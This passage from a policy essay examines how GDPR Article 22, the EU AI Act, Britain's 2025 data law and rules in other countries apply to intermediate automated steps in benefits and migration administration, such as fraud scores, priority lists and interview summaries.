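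If an incident database relies on press reports, as the AI Incident Database largely does, sorting its entries by the step that was automated would show only what journalists had noticed. Official registers are a better starting point because an agency should list a tool whether or not it has caused trouble. But registers can be incomplete, and Britain's was missing both of the Home Office's asylum tools. A register also needs to record which step each tool automates and how many cases it handles, or nobody can compare the steps.

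An auditor could get a fairer comparison by choosing agencies at random, listing every automated step in each, and rechecking a random sample of cases from every step. The sample would have to include people the software passed over and people who gave up before applying. In South Africa, checking only refused applications would have missed most of the people who disappeared from the system in April 2022.

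## What the law counts as a decision

Dana Holt, the invented claimant, could appeal against her award but not against the risk score, the queue or the summary that shaped it. Most laws on automation give people rights only against a "decision", so the reach of those rights depends on how broadly courts interpret that word. Since 2023, European judges have interpreted it broadly enough to cover some intermediate steps. Over the same period, Britain has relaxed its rules and the EU has postponed part of its own.

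### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's behaviour, reliability or finances. An organisation may take such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, when they are necessary for a contract, or under a law that contains suitable safeguards. The person can ask about the logic involved, and the safeguards should normally let them contest the result and have a human review the case.

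The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to say that somebody else made the decision. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, the German credit agency SCHUFA told her that its customers decided whom to do business with. It disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection regulator in Hesse took no action, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be a decision.

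In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, so a credit score can count as one. Producing the score was profiling, so it was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because according to the German court a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or get one from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

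Public agencies can still argue that their scores are not decisions. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, whereas a benefits agency usually scores its own claimants and holds all the information itself. Verfassungsblog (2023) also observed that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding, which rested on evidence about what banks did. A similar finding is hard to reach when an agency keeps no record of how closely its staff follow a score.

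"Almost all cases" is also an odd measure of influence. Suppose visa officials refuse 25% of applicants rated red and 5% of equally qualified applicants rated green. The red rating makes refusal five times as likely, yet three-quarters of red applicants still get a visa, so the rating would not count as settling "almost all cases". Conversely, officials might agree with a score 98% of the time because most cases are easy and they would have reached the same answer without it. Better evidence would be how often they follow a wrong score.

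### Later rulings

The CJEU ruled on credit scores again in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, according to its press release. It reaffirmed that calculating such a score is an automated decision (NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*). According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that customers can understand which of their data it used and how. If losing a €10-a-month phone contract can be serious enough for Article 22, several weeks without a benefit presumably can be too.

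The most relevant case for public agencies comes from Austria, where the public employment service built a model that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The service wanted to concentrate help on the middle group, and people in the lowest group could not get the most expensive training. Advisers had the final say, but the data protection authority banned the model from January 2021, arguing that the instructions telling advisers to think for themselves were only internal guidelines and did not bind the service.

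Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's highest administrative court held that an adviser's final say did not by itself take the model outside Article 22. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, explain that the instructions to advisers did not rule out the score being decisive in practice. The court sent the case back to a lower court.

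In September 2025 the lower court ruled that the model complied with GDPR Article 22. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court found that advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them, had training in what the model left out, and could correct a score without the program changing it back. Managers could step in if an adviser accepted every score. The court saw "no indications" that advisers treated the score as decisive.

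These protections are sensible and better than most agencies have. But they consist of training and procedure, and do not show how often advisers changed a score or whether they changed the right ones. The experiments on human oversight suggest that good instructions are weak evidence of what people do.

### Is being selected for a check a decision?

SCHUFA caused alarm in the Netherlands, where agencies screen millions of tax returns and benefit claims. In March 2024 the government's lawyers advised that using a profile to select someone for an extra check was probably an Article 22 decision. No Dutch law specifically authorised such selection, so if the lawyers were right, all of it was unlawful.

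The data protection authority disagreed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, accepted that the selection was a decision, since any choice a system makes that has consequences for a person counts as one. But it thought that an ordinary, foreseeable check did not affect people seriously enough, even if it took them some time and trouble. In its view, an unannounced home visit prompted only by the software would be serious enough, as would a risk label that the agency stored or shared with other bodies, or one that led to repeated intrusive investigations.

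The authority set five conditions for screening without a special law. An agency must deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand and recheck it periodically. A person must intervene meaningfully before the selection has consequences, the selection must have no other serious effects, and the people concerned must be able to find out about it. The government adopted this advice in December 2024.

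The authority says that officials must know how the selection works and be able to judge whether it was right in the particular case. This conflicts with good practice elsewhere. Hiding the score from staff, as DWP does with Universal Credit advances, can prevent automation bias, but under the authority's test it also means that nobody has reviewed the selection.

Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, thinks the authority is wrong here, because Article 22 does not specify what officials must know. In her view, the test is whether anything besides the score determined the check. Amsterdam's Smart Check probably passed, because staff worked through a six-question checklist before sending a flagged application to investigators. The Dutch childcare model probably would have failed, because it sent the highest-scoring claims straight to officials.

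Çapkurt also describes a way to challenge profiling without showing that there was a decision. Profiling usually interferes with private life, and European human rights law requires a sufficiently precise legal basis for such interference. In 2020 a court in The Hague used this rule to strike down the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because nobody told people that it had processed their data. Claimants who win such an argument can benefit because Dutch courts usually exclude evidence that an agency obtained by violating a fundamental right.

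Neither approach works unless agencies know which automated tools they use. According to a document on the website 1848, a Dutch government study found no sign of fully automated decisions based on profiling in public services. But some of the agencies interviewed were still listing their tools, and some were unsure what counted as a tool. In August 2025 the data protection authority urgently asked the tax office for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)).

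### The AI Act's list and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems first by their purpose. Its third annex lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. In migration, they include assessing the risks a person poses and helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. Because the list includes helping officials, it covers tools that never decide anything themselves. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, logs and human oversight.

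Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify if its intended purpose is one of these:

- a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents into categories or spotting duplicates;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a letter;
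- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment or influencing it unless a person properly reviews the result;
- a "preparatory task" for an assessment, such as indexing a file or translating a document.

A listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption. A model that scores benefit claimants for fraud therefore stays high-risk even if its maker calls it a preparatory tool. But the profiling rule does not add systems to the list, so a program that profiles patients to fill appointment slots is not high-risk merely because it profiles them.

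The provider, usually the company or agency that developed the system, judges for itself whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. The Act covers only AI, so it excludes programs that just carry out rules written entirely by people. It would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Michigan's logic trees, though they did more damage than most risk models.

None of these duties applies to benefits or migration systems yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for systems on the list to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Older systems also have a grace period, which in the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030.

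### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request.

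The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The government had considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove obstacles to innovation (Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*). Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain restricted. To automate them fully, an agency needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest and, in most cases, a law that requires or authorises the decision.

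The Act does not define "meaningful", but it sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as fully automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, so merely having a reject button is presumably not enough. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology office, similarly says that review must be more than a token gesture.

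With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations stating that a given arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement. They could rule out one-click acceptance or approve it. The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

SCHUFA does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. The British wording also makes the SCHUFA approach harder to adopt, because the test is whether a person was involved in taking the decision. A caseworker who signs a refusal is clearly involved in it, even if software produced the file.

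Britain's register of algorithms has a wider scope. Government departments must publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A tool that summarises interviews can meet that description even though a summary is not a decision. But the register is based on government policy, not statute, and an entry gives nobody a right to object. The register is also incomplete, since the asylum tools are missing from it.

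### The United States, Canada and Australia

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose "output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects (quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). Agencies must test such systems before use and assess their impact. Because the definition includes actions, it could cover an arrest list or a frozen payment. But "a principal basis" excludes tools that only slightly influence an official's decision, and the memorandum does not govern the states, which run food assistance and unemployment insurance.

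Canada's rules for federal departments cover more of the process. The directive applies to systems that "fully or partially automate an administrative decision", according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. As worded in a 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the scope clause also includes "a related assessment about a client", a description that easily fits a triage score.

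Australia has promised more regulation of automated decisions than it has passed. By July 2026 the government had outlined a framework for these decisions as one of five AI safety priorities (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The Robodebt inquiry had called for such a framework. Santow (a former human rights commissioner) and Sacher (2026) criticised a government bill on disability insurance that would allow automated decisions with few safeguards.

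In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), because the promised framework still did not exist. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. A narrower amendment to the Privacy Act, passed in 2024 and due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes a significant decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one.

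### Four tools under the EU and British rules

The table applies these tests to four kinds of intermediate step, treating the British tools as if they also operated in the EU. Its answers are analysis, since no court has settled the question for any of these steps.

| Tool | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act | UK Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud referral score | Arguable: depends on how long the check holds up payment | Probably covered: benefit eligibility is listed, and profiling rules out an exemption | Probably not covered: an employee decides whether to pay |
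| Enforcement priority list | Arguable: depends on how closely officials follow it | Probably not covered if people wrote all the rules; covered if it learned from past cases to assess risk | Arguable: one click may not be meaningful |
| Interview summary | Probably not covered: it does not score the claimant, and a caseworker decides | Arguable: asylum is listed, but a summary may be "preparatory" | Probably not covered, unless the caseworker relies on it alone |
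| Scheduling tool | Unlikely for a wait of minutes, arguable for one of months | Probably not covered: scheduling is not listed | Same as Article 22: no person sets each place in the queue, so the length of the wait matters |

When software scores claims for fraud, the legal safeguards on automated decisions can protect the wrong claimant. If the software pays an unflagged claim with no human involved, the payment is an automated decision with a legal effect, so the safeguards apply to someone who has no reason to complain. A claimant who is flagged, and whose money is on hold, loses those safeguards because an official handles the claim.

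A priority list raises a similar problem. Home Office staff review the cases that IPIC recommends for action, so a member of staff must at least click before anyone near the top of the list is detained. Nobody reviews the cases near the bottom. A migrant left there for years may have a stronger argument that no human was involved, but would have to persuade a court that not being reached counts as a decision.

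If a court found that officials merely rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations, the Home Office would have to show that it met the stricter conditions for sensitive data, because the program can use health and ethnicity. It could not just offer a review afterwards.

The largest gap concerns interview summaries. The GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate covers a faulty summary like Dawit Bekele's, but Article 22 probably does not. Whether the AI Act's exemption applies would depend on whether summarizing an interview is preparation, like translating it, or part of assessing the evidence. Summarizing, unlike translating, requires choosing what matters. That seems a good reason to deny the exemption, though a developer could reply that caseworkers must still read the transcript.

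### Whether preparatory tools should be exempt

The main argument for exemptions is that the rules should be proportionate. A program that finds duplicate documents would gain little from a full risk assessment, and the cost might stop a small agency from using it. The stakes are higher for screening. The Dutch authority calls automated selection indispensable, and random checks would burden more honest people, as the Universal Credit figures suggested. The EU's amendments also aimed to reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

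However, the exemptions depend on what a tool is meant to do, while the harm depends on how people use it. A caseworker with twelve minutes for a file may rely on a summary without reading the file itself. The provider also decides whether its own tool is exempt, usually before anyone has used it on real people. If it decides that the tool will not influence outcomes, the agency has less reason to check. A claimant who later argues, as OQ did, that the output determined the decision will then lack the evidence. Çapkurt makes the same point about Article 22, arguing that OQ could win because the court knew what banks did with a poor score, and that agencies are seldom so open.

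A workable compromise would exempt purely clerical tools but require evidence for any tool that selects or rewrites what an official sees. An agency could give the same files to two groups of caseworkers, one with the tool's summaries and one without, and compare their decisions. For a tool used on tens of thousands of asylum claims, a few thousand paired decisions would be feasible. A small council could not run such a trial and would have to rely on results from a larger agency, whose staff might work differently.
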